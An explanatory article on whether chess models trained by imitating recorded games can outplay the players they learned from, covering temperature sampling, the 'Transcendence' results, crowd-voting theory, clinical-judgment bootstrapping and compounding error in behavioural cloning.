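# Whether a model that imitates recorded play can exceed the skill of the players it learned from

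## What is imitation of recorded play, and what counts as exceeding the players?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by predicting the decisions of others. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program learns from a fixed record of situations and the choices made in them, and gets no reward for winning. The people or programs that made those choices are called demonstrators. Board games suit the method because there are move-by-move records of hundreds of millions of games.

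Some chess models trained only to predict moves have outplayed every player whose games they learned from. Another model, trained to predict how a chess engine evaluates each move, plays at grandmaster level against people but is weaker than the engine. Researchers mostly start from the assumption that an imitator should be no better than its original. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a common confusion about how an imitator could outperform an expert. It explains that imitation methods are generally designed to replicate behaviour, and only a few add a mechanism for improving on it.

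### From a record to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible decision in each situation. For chess, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) defines a state as a board position, an action as a legal move, and the human policy as the distribution of moves that people choose in each position. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a program that learns from human games to predict the move a human will play, whereas chess engines are usually built to find the move a player should make.

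Suppose both sides push the king's pawn two squares and White then brings the queen out to the edge of the board (1.e4 e5 2.Qh5). The queen attacks Black's pawn on e5, and Black has 26 legal replies. In *King's Pawn Game*, published by the chess site Lichess and covering players rated 1000 to 2500, 49% defend the pawn with a knight (2...Nc6). Another 4% push a pawn at the queen (2...g6), which looks natural but is a blunder, because the queen takes on e5 with check and then captures the rook in the corner. White won 79% of the games after this pawn move, compared with 48% after the knight move.

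An untrained network might give each legal reply the same probability, about 0.04. Training takes the recorded decisions a batch at a time and computes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single decision is −log P(move played | position). The loss is zero if the network gave the move a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A small adjustment to the network's weights then raises the probability of the move the player chose, leaving less for the other moves. Games with 2...Nc6 raise the probability of that move, while games with 2...g6 lower it, and these effects balance when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the record.

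With the Lichess figures and natural logarithms, the even spread has an average loss of 3.26 in this position. A network that reproduces the human frequencies has a loss of 1.58, the lowest possible. A network that puts a probability of 0.9 on the knight move and shrinks the probabilities of all other replies in proportion would blunder with 2...g6 only a fifth as often as people do, but its loss is 2.11. Because that loss is higher, training moves the network away from this safer policy and towards the human one, including the blunder. The loss doesn't depend on who won, so if 60% of players had pushed the pawn, the network would learn to push it 60% of the time.

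Counting frequencies like this works only near the start of a game, because nearly every position after about move 15 is new. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 14.7% of the boards in its test games also appeared in its largest training set, most of them from the first few moves. In an unfamiliar position, the network's probabilities estimate what the demonstrators would have done, based on what they did in positions with similar features. Much of the later argument depends on how good such estimates can be.

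To play a game, the program has to turn probabilities into a move, and a setting called temperature controls how. One standard rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes and the program samples from what it learned. Near 0 it always takes the commonest move, meaning the one with the highest probability. For a network that had learned the Lichess frequencies exactly, the position above would come out like this:

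| Black's reply | Temperature 1 (the human frequencies) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nc6 | 49% | 81% | 100% |
| Nf6 | 16% | 9% | 0% |
| d6 | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Qf6 | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| g6 (the blunder) | 4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Qe7 | 4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| All others | 4% | 0.1% | 0% |

Predicting human moves well is different from playing well. Prediction is usually scored by the share of positions in which the network's most likely move is the one the human made. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 57.1% for a model called Maia-3, the best result at the time. Scores are limited because people choose different moves in the same position. After 2.Qh5, for example, a predictor without further information about the player cannot beat 49%.

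Whether a network outplays the people it imitates can depend on its inputs. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two networks that differed only in whether they had access to the players' clocks. They sampled moves at temperature 1 and graded them with the engine Stockfish. When players had less than 5% of their time left, the network without the clock chose moves 14.9 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) better than the humans' moves, but when players had plenty of time, it chose worse moves than they did. It had learned a single blend of hurried and unhurried play and used it regardless of the time left. It exceeded the players in time trouble only because its inputs left out the time pressure they were under. That advantage does not reflect a better understanding of chess, and it is a reason to ask what conditions the humans played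 under whenever a model is claimed to exceed them.

### What the record contains

Game records differ in how much they contain beyond the moves, and this limits what an imitator can do with them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used records with almost nothing beyond the moves. Its models were trained only on games by players below a set rating. They receive a game as a string of text and predict what comes next. The string has no ratings and no picture of the board. It includes the result only at the very end, where it cannot inform the prediction of any earlier move. Such a model has to blend all the players together, except to the extent that repeated early blunders reveal who is playing.

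A model that is given the players' ratings can imitate different skill levels separately instead of blending them. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings as input along with the position, so a user can ask for the move of a 1200-rated player or a 2400-rated one. It also has a second output, trained on game results, that predicts a win, draw or loss. In 2020, Maia separated skill levels more crudely, using one network for each of nine rating bands, and each network predicted best for players rated near its own band.

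A move's win rate reflects the players as well as the move. In the Lichess figures, 1% of players answer 2.Qh5 with the bishop move 2...Bc5, which lets White take the e5 pawn with check, yet Black won 58% of those games. Perhaps the people who choose it are stronger or better prepared than their opponents.

Other records leave out the humans' choice of moves. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each, at 50 milliseconds a move, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. In the behavioural cloning version of their experiment, the network learns to predict the move that Stockfish rated highest. Stockfish is therefore the demonstrator and the humans supplied only the positions, so it would not be surprising if the network outplayed them.

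Researchers commonly call this distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the word only when the learner copies the teacher's full probability distribution, not just its final choice. Under either definition, the teacher's skill seems to limit the learner's. Ruoss and colleagues thought the method "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", which was Stockfish.

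### What imitation leaves out

Strong chess programs have mostly relied on search, which means examining possible future moves and replies before choosing. After 2.Qh5, a searching program tries 2...g6, examines White's captures, finds that the queen can take on e5 with check and then capture the rook, and rejects the move. It needs no record of anyone making that mistake. An imitator of the kind described here doesn't search. Its network processes the position once and returns probabilities. It may have learned from thousands of examples to recognise the patterns that go with a lost rook, but it doesn't calculate whether a move loses the rook in the current position.

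Self-play instead provides feedback. The program plays against copies of itself and learns by reinforcement, trying decisions and becoming more likely to repeat those that bring reward. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, combined self-play with search. If pushing the pawn keeps losing a rook, such a program learns to push it less often, whatever humans do, and it can come to play moves that appear in no human record.

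Maia makes a neat contrast, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept AlphaZero's type of network, replaced the self-play games with human ones and switched off the search. What remains is imitation alone. (A learner can also use the results in a fixed record to improve on the decisions in it, without playing any new games. That is offline reinforcement learning, and it has a goal that imitation lacks.)

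### How ratings measure strength

Claims about who outplays whom usually rest on ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated A who meets a player rated B has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^((B−A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 500 gives about 0.95. This is a share of the points, not a chance of winning: 90 wins and 10 draws in 100 games would produce it. After each game the players' ratings move according to how far the actual score departed from the expected one. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2, which also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is.

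The formula uses only the difference between A and B. Adding 1000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating has no meaning apart from the pool of players who produced it. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) calls its scale arbitrary in its regulations. Lichess starts new players at 1500, whereas FIDE bases a first rating on a player's first results. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, Lichess ratings are often higher than FIDE ratings, and ratings are useful only for comparing players within one pool.

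Ruoss and colleagues found that a single model's rating depended on which opponents it played. Their largest network, which learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations and not just its chosen moves, earned a rating of 2895 on Lichess against humans and 2299 against other programs. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the higher one would be expected to score 97% against a player with the lower one, yet both belong to the same network. The researchers suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on and sometimes escape, that humans and programs play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Whatever the causes, showing that a model beats its demonstrators requires rating both in the same pool, or at least connecting them through opponents that both have played.

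### Four standards of success

Even when the ratings are reliable, "better than the players" can mean several things, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one meaning with evidence for another.

The least demanding standard is to play better than the average player in the record. If the record includes both masters and beginners, a model can meet this standard and still lose to many of the players it learned from.

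A harder test is to be better than the best single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and define it exactly. Let a reward function score each decision in each situation, and let R be a policy's average reward over a set of test situations. Then a model transcends its k demonstrators when

R(model) > max(R(demonstrator 1), …, R(demonstrator k)).

They prove that if all the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, a perfect copy sampled at temperature 1 never exceeds the players in this sense, but the same copy sampled at a low temperature sometimes can.

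Playing better than all the demonstrators consulting together is harder still. *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a blog post that shares its title with the research paper, describes a novice named Ben who plays a 1400-rated opponent in front of a hall full of 1000-rated players. Everyone in the audience shouts a move, and Ben plays the loudest suggestion. Because most of the audience rarely make the same blunder at the same time, Ben plays better than any of them would alone, but exactly as well as they do as a group. A model that always picks the most common move is in roughly the same position, so it can beat every demonstrator individually without beating their vote.

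Voting is also a rather poor way for a group to consult. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a group can do better by passing each question to a specialist or by having specialists reason together. The standard for exceeding the group therefore depends on how much the imagined demonstrators may consult one another.

The last standard is to find something none of the demonstrators knew. Zhang and colleagues say they have not met it, because removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues test a borderline case, in which a question requires two facts, each known to a different simulated expert. No expert could answer alone, so a correct answer goes beyond what any one of them knew, but two experts could have worked it out by talking to each other. An answer would be new to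 the whole group only if the experts could not have worked it out together.

This standard also concerns something other than score. A player could beat the whole hall for years by never blundering, without having a new idea, and a weak player could stumble on a new idea and still lose. If there were a brilliant reply to 2.Qh5 that nobody had tried, a network that matched the record would give it a probability close to zero, and lowering the temperature would reduce that probability further. If imitation can produce new ideas at all, they should therefore appear outside the opening, in positions the record does not cover, where the network has to generalize from what it learned.

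## Why does a faithful copy play no better than its sources, and how can the commonest move beat them?

Suppose two players meet the same chess positions many times. One finds the best move 70% of the time and the other 50%. A network that perfectly learns an equal number of decisions from each will find the best move 60% of the time if it samples at temperature 1, so it plays better than the weaker player but worse than the stronger one. More data will not help, because the network already matches the record exactly.

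### Why the copy earns the average

Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of demonstrators. Write f₁(y|x) for the probability that demonstrator 1 makes decision y in situation x. With k demonstrators, the network with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss gives each decision the mean of their probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k.

To find a policy's expected reward in a situation, multiply the reward of each possible decision by its probability and add up the results. The rewards are fixed numbers, so averaging the policies simply averages what they earn:

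R(copy) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k)).

A faithful copy's performance is an average of its demonstrators' performance, so it cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. This is the full proof of the paper's Proposition 1. The copy equals the best demonstrator only when all the demonstrators are equally good.

The proof gives the learner unlimited data and lets it fit any function, so poor training does not explain the ceiling. It also assumes that all the demonstrators face the same mix of situations, that every situation can appear in training, and that in each situation every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the decision. The last assumption matters most. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time in one half of the positions and 50% in the other, with opposite strengths. Both average 70%. If the record contains only each annotator's decisions from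 their strong half, a plain copy at temperature 1 is right 90% of the time and beats them both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal contributions might let a copy beat its sources, and leave the analysis to future work.

Their proof concerns single decisions, but chess players care about the result of a game, and the averaging applies there too. If all the demonstrators faced the same opposition and the copy faces it too, a perfect copy that takes into account all the moves so far will produce complete games with the same frequencies as the record. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, weighted by the number of games each contributed. The players no longer need to contribute equally in every position. The annotators escaped the ceiling because someone chose which positions each of them would label, and no one can assign positions that way when players record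 whole games.

### What a low temperature changes

The averaged policy ranks the moves, and a program that always takes the top-ranked move instead of sampling can earn much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently from the power rule. They replace each probability q with one proportional to e^(q/τ), where τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0, both rules converge to always choosing the most common move, or to choosing evenly among the most common moves if several tie.

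By Proposition 2, playing the most common move beats the best demonstrator if and only if the copy also does so at and below some temperature less than 1. As the temperature falls, the copy's reward approaches that of the most common move, so if the most common move earns more than the best demonstrator, the copy does too once the temperature is low enough. The proposition does not establish whether the most common move is any good, but it reduces the question to a vote in which each demonstrator's probabilities are the ballots.

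Proposition 3 gives a case in which the vote must succeed. A single demonstrator knows the best move but, with probability ρ, picks at random from all the possible moves. Suppose a position has 26 legal moves, one of them best, and ρ is 0.9, so the player guesses nine times out of ten. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/26, or about 13.5%, and each of the others has about 3.5%. The player is wrong about 86.5% of the time, but the most common move is still the best one, as it is for any ρ below 1.

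In Proposition 4, several demonstrators divide the possible situations among themselves, and each plays perfectly in one part and at random everywhere else. With ten such specialists and 26 legal moves, one specialist plays the best move and nine guess, so the averaged policy gives the best move a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/26. The single player who guesses nine times out of ten produces the same probabilities. A network that learns from moves alone could not distinguish the two records and would improve on both in the same way. The only extra condition is that the test must include situations from at least two parts, since otherwise one specialist would already be perfect.

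Both propositions assume that errors are uniformly random, which simplifies the proof but isn't true of people. Zhang and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a small simulation. They generated data points with 100 coordinates, sorted them into ten classes with a linear rule, and gave each of five simulated experts a distorted copy of that rule. Each expert mislabelled the same points every time, but different experts made different mistakes. A linear model trained on 10,000 examples, each labelled by a randomly chosen expert, beat the best of the five when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. So even consistent errors can cancel out, as long as the other experts don't share them.

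A model that plays the most common move can beat its sources even if it learned from only two players. Suppose both players choose the best move 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one makes a mistaken capture and the other makes a mistaken retreat. Averaging their choices gives 40% to the best move and 30% to each mistake, so the most common move is the best one.

### When the crowd falls into a trap

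Suppose 100 players face the same position, and 40 choose the best move while 20 choose each of three bad ones. A copy that samples at temperature 1 plays the best move 40% of the time, but a copy that picks the most common move plays it every time.

If 55 of 100 players make the same mistake, 40 find the best move and five choose various other moves, sampling is still right 40% of the time, but the most common move is always wrong. A low temperature then turns a frequent mistake into a certain one. The mistake doesn't need a majority, because it would still be the most common move if 41 players made it and 40 found the best move. A low temperature removes the pawn push that loses a rook after 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 only because few players choose it.

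A low temperature therefore improves play in some positions and worsens it in others. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in 80% of positions, but only a quarter find it in the remaining 20%, where a trap is more popular. The average player is right 53% of the time. The most common move is right 80% of the time, so a model that always plays it beats every player whose accuracy is below 80%. If the record includes a master who is right 90% of the time, the model beats nearly everyone but still has not transcended its demonstrators. Transcendence requires that the best player not be too far above the rest, which is presumably one reason Zhang and colleagues capped the ratings for their chess models.

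Modest gains per move add up over a game. If a player makes a serious error on 5% of moves, independently each time, the chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 67%.

### How many opinions a crowd contains

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic mathematics of such votes in 1785. In his jury theorem there are two options, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing correctly. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. With voters who are each right 60% of the time, a group of 11 is right 75% of the time and a group of 101 about 98%. If the probability is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows. With voters who are each right 40% of the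 time, a group of 11 is right 25% of the time and a group of 101 only about 2%. In chess, wrong votes can split among many bad moves, so the right move can win with less than half the votes, as it did with 40% in the vote above.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Chess players learn from the same books and videos and miss the same kinds of tactics. A standard formula shows how much this costs. Let n judges make errors of equal typical size, with the same correlation ρ between any two of them (in the noisy-player example ρ stood for something else). If each error has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is n + n(n−1)ρ, so the variance of their average is [1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. An average of m independent judges would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the group is equivalent:

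m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

For 100 judges whose errors correlate at 0.3, this gives 100/30.7, or about three.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | 10,000 judges count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However large the group, m never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula is exact for averages of numerical judgments and only a rough guide for votes, but votes are limited in a similar way. A majority of three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is correct 65% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 such voters under Condorcet's theorem. Adding games by similar players helps a network estimate move frequencies more precisely but does little to make the most common move correct.

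A vote has another limit when each voter submits a single answer. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that no choice of weights can then elect an answer that nobody gave. If the voters instead submit their probabilities for every answer, one that was nobody's first choice can win, as the best move did for the two players with opposite weaknesses. In a test of nine small language models on 1,560 questions, pooling the models' probabilities for every answer scored 8.4 percentage points higher than a plain majority vote. Weighting each model by its estimated reliability added another 5.5 points, bringing accuracy to 76.9%, 2.0 points above the best single model.

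An imitator trained on many decisions per player is closer to the pooled version, because players who vary their moves reveal something about their second choices. But the pooled version can still be wrong. Rozza and colleagues give an illustrative case in which three of five voters favour the wrong answer, and an equally weighted pool picks it. The pool picks the right answer only if the reliable voters get more weight. They estimate those weights from patterns of agreement across questions, without an answer key. A network that learns from an anonymous mixture of games has no comparable way to give one player's decisions more weight than another's.

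### When a model of one judge beats the judge

Psychologists found this effect in single judges, not crowds, decades before anyone tried it in chess. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a crude imitation of an expert could predict better than the expert. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They based their ratings on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The patients had clear diagnoses, about half psychotic and half neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings.

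For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. This was behavioural cloning with a very simple model. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while the typical model reached 0.31, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the people they imitated. Memorising the cases does not explain the result, because when he built each model from about a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 79% of the comparisons.

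His explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to rate identical profiles differently, while a formula always rates them the same. Such a clinician corresponds to the single noisy demonstrator in Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3. A linear formula has no temperature setting, but always outputting its central prediction has much the same effect as a temperature near 0.

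Goldberg could also show what the imitation lost. He used an equation, developed by other psychologists in 1964, that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what each formula leaves unexplained, so it captures any valid insight of the judge's that a weighted sum cannot express. The model of the judge has an accuracy of G·Rₑ. Compared with the judge, it gains G·Rₑ·(1−Rₛ) by being consistent and loses the term containing C.

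For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's consistency added about 0.07 and the loss of the judge's insight subtracted nearly 0.05, which leaves the small net advantage that Goldberg found. The judges knew something that their models missed, but they applied it too unevenly to benefit from it.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, and this composite reached 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A linear model of the composite did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency and the model still discarded the insight. The composite's advantage was small for so many people. The correlation formula gives a rise from 0.28 to 0.35 if any two psychologists' ratings correlate at about 0.63, which makes the 29 equivalent to about one and a half independent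 raters. The best individual psychologist beat the composite, at 0.39.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether the model extracts the expert's wisdom and leaves out the noise by replacing the weights learned from judges with random ones. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, kept only the direction of each factor's effect, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour, and drew the sizes of the weights at random. They did this 10,000 times for each data set. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

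| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
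| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as those models, and equal weights did better than both. On Dawes's reading, the experts contributed their knowledge of which factors to consider and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Their exact weights added little. This weakens the claim that an imitator exceeds its source by removing the errors from a subtle skill, since almost any consistent rule that used the right information would have beaten the judges in these tasks.

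Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and the models of them about 72%. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officers. A copy's success can evidently depend on the form of its inputs.

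Later reviews gave the effect broader support. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 experimental settings in 78 papers. The judges' correlation with the truth averaged 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for models of them. The advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. The models were ahead in 42 of 52 tasks, and their average lead across all 52 was 0.07. The lead was 0.12 against novices but only 0.03 against experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. The effect is therefore well supported for people in general but uncertain for experts, whose judgments presumably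 contain less noise for a model to remove and more insight that it could lose.

None of these models corrects an error that the judge makes consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if several judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will reproduce it. Similarly, if 55 players out of 100 make the same mistake, a model that plays their most common move will make it too.

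### Why a copy can be worse than its source

So far we have assumed that the copy is perfect or loses only noise. Real copies also make errors of their own, and in a sequence of decisions one error can cause others. A network that imitates strong players might see thousands of games in which Black defends the e5 pawn and hardly any in which Black has lost a rook by move four. If it pushes the wrong pawn once, it has to continue from a kind of position those players avoided, and its next moves are likely to be worse too.

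Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples. An imitator breaks the assumption as soon as it acts, because its own decisions determine which situations it meets next. Suppose that the demonstrator always makes the same decision in the same situation, and that the copy departs from it with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. If a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, the copy's expected shortfall is at most of the order of

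min(H, εH²).

The square comes from adding up the steps that a first departure could spoil. The chance of a first departure at any given step is at most ε, and a departure at step t can spoil that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps gives a bound of εH(H+1)/2. With 40 steps and an error rate of 1%, the average loss would be 0.4 points if each error spoiled only its own step, but could be about 8 of the 40 if it also spoiled every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes these compounding losses to an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

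The worst case described by the bound can occur. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that Ross and Bagnell showed quadratic growth in a problem with just three states. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) adds that no better guarantee can follow from the copy's error rate alone. A better guarantee requires more assumptions about the task or different data.

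One way to collect different data is to let the copy act and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations that result. DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, trains on those corrections. Let μ be the most that a single wrong decision can reduce the score when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound on the copy's shortfall then grows with μH instead of H². This is a large improvement when mistakes are easy to repair, but it disappears when one mistake can ruin the whole result. The method also can't be applied to an old record of games, because no one can ask the players what they would have done in positions they never reached.

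Foster and colleagues found a more encouraging result for fixed records. Earlier analyses mostly counted how often the copy's decision differed from the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that chess imitators already use. Added up over a game, the loss equals −log of the probability that the copy would make the demonstrator's entire sequence of decisions. A low total therefore limits how far the copy can stray over a complete game, and not just at one move. For a demonstrator that always makes the same decision in the same situation, they proved that the shortfall is at most of the order of

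R · log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward, n is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner could represent. The number of steps does not appear. In chess only the result counts, so R is 1 however long the game lasts. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with H and the dependence is linear, still much better than quadratic. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once the rewards were put on the same scale.

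This result applies only when the learner uses one set of parameters throughout, as chess networks do, and can represent the demonstrator's policy. The second condition is plausible for a network copying human habits but doubtful for one copying an engine that searches millions of positions. Demonstrators who vary their choices, as people do, are also harder to copy. For tasks with a reward at every step, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives bounds of H·log|Π|/n for consistent demonstrators and H·√(log|Π|/n) for varying ones. Halving the first bound takes twice as many games, while halving the second takes four times as many.

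Board games are also a mild case because a move either matches the demonstrator's or doesn't, whereas a robot arm can be slightly off at every moment. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors in such continuous tasks can grow exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that, in one case, errors grow as fast as 2^H over H steps for a policy that looks only at the current state. Committing to k actions at a time cuts this growth to about (k+1)^(H/k). Over 40 steps, with blocks of five actions, it falls from about a trillion to under two million.

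The theory of the most common move also does not account for compounding error. Zhang and colleagues measure reward over a fixed set of situations, all of which can occur in training. In a game, the positions a program reaches depend on its own moves and its opponents'. A program that always plays the most common move avoids the demonstrators' rare blunders, which should usually keep it in familiar positions. But if it plays better than they did, it may also reach winning positions that they seldom had the chance to play. Zhang and colleagues' propositions do not cover those positions, so they cannot guarantee that playing the most common move in each position will win more games.

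## Can a chess model trained only on weak players outplay them all?

A chess model that plays the most common move can outplay the players it learned from, sometimes by hundreds of rating points. The Lichess program maia1, which runs one of the Maia networks, consistently achieved a rating of around 1500, although its training games came only from players rated 1100 to 1200. Zhang and colleagues name this as the primary inspiration for their main experiment, in which they trained networks on games that excluded every player above a set rating. Only two of the three networks finished well above that limit.

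### Learning from text, with a cap on the players

Zhang and colleagues took their games from Lichess's public database for January to October 2023, which holds about a billion games. They set rating caps of 1000, 1300 and 1500 and trained a separate model under each, called here the 1000, 1300 and 1500 models. They named the models ChessFormers, but the 2026 Chessformer of Monroe and colleagues is a different design. A cap excludes only stronger players, so the 1500 model also learned from players rated below 1000.

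Each model is a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, with 50 million adjustable weights. It predicts a game's text one character at a time, choosing from 32 possible characters. It is given neither a board nor the rules, so it must infer where the pieces stand from the moves alone, as a blindfold player does. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 125,000 characters each, for a total of 12.5 billion characters, or very roughly 28 million games of 40 moves. Each model took 6 to 12 hours to train on Nvidia's H100 processors.

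To rate the models on the Lichess scale, Zhang and colleagues needed opponents with known Lichess ratings. They chose Stockfish at levels 1, 3 and 5. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) explains that Stockfish can still look far ahead at low levels but deliberately picks inferior moves, more often the lower the level. Zhang and colleagues had the three levels play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, and obtained ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of about 45 to 59 points. Each capped model then played 100 games against each level, losing any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

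Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 would expect to score about 5 points in 300 such games, a player rated 1300 about 24, and a player rated 1500 about 57. That many games is enough to tell a 1000-rated player from a 1500-rated one. But a player rated 1450 would expect 47 points, and chance alone can shift a total of that size by about 12 points either way, so small differences between the models mean little.

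### What the low temperature changed

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 model and the 1300 model both reached roughly 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model at about 1450. The 1500 model played at close to the level of the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.5 and report that the models exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. This is in line with their proof that a faithful copy scores no higher than its best source.

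The comparison across temperatures is the best evidence in the study because the network, its training games and its opponents stay the same. None of them can explain why the network outplays the players it learned from at one temperature but not at another.

The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from, using 100 games that the 1000 model had played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. For each of the model's moves, about 38 a game, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the probability of winning after each. They repeated this at a temperature of 0.75.

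| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Move is the engine's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Move is among the engine's top three | 44.0% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| Move is among the engine's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

The average gain from the lowest temperature is 2.15 percentage points per move, with a margin of 0.17. In many positions the temperature makes little difference, but in some the gain exceeds five points. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder badly, with different players blundering in different positions.

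Some positions in the paper illustrate how lowering the temperature helps the model avoid mistakes. In one, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move except one rook move loses a lot of material. At temperature 1 the model spreads its probability over several moves, but as the temperature falls it settles on that rook move. In another, the queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. A low temperature steers the model towards a safe pawn capture with check instead. Because the researchers chose these positions as illustrations, the examples don't show how often lowering the temperature helps.

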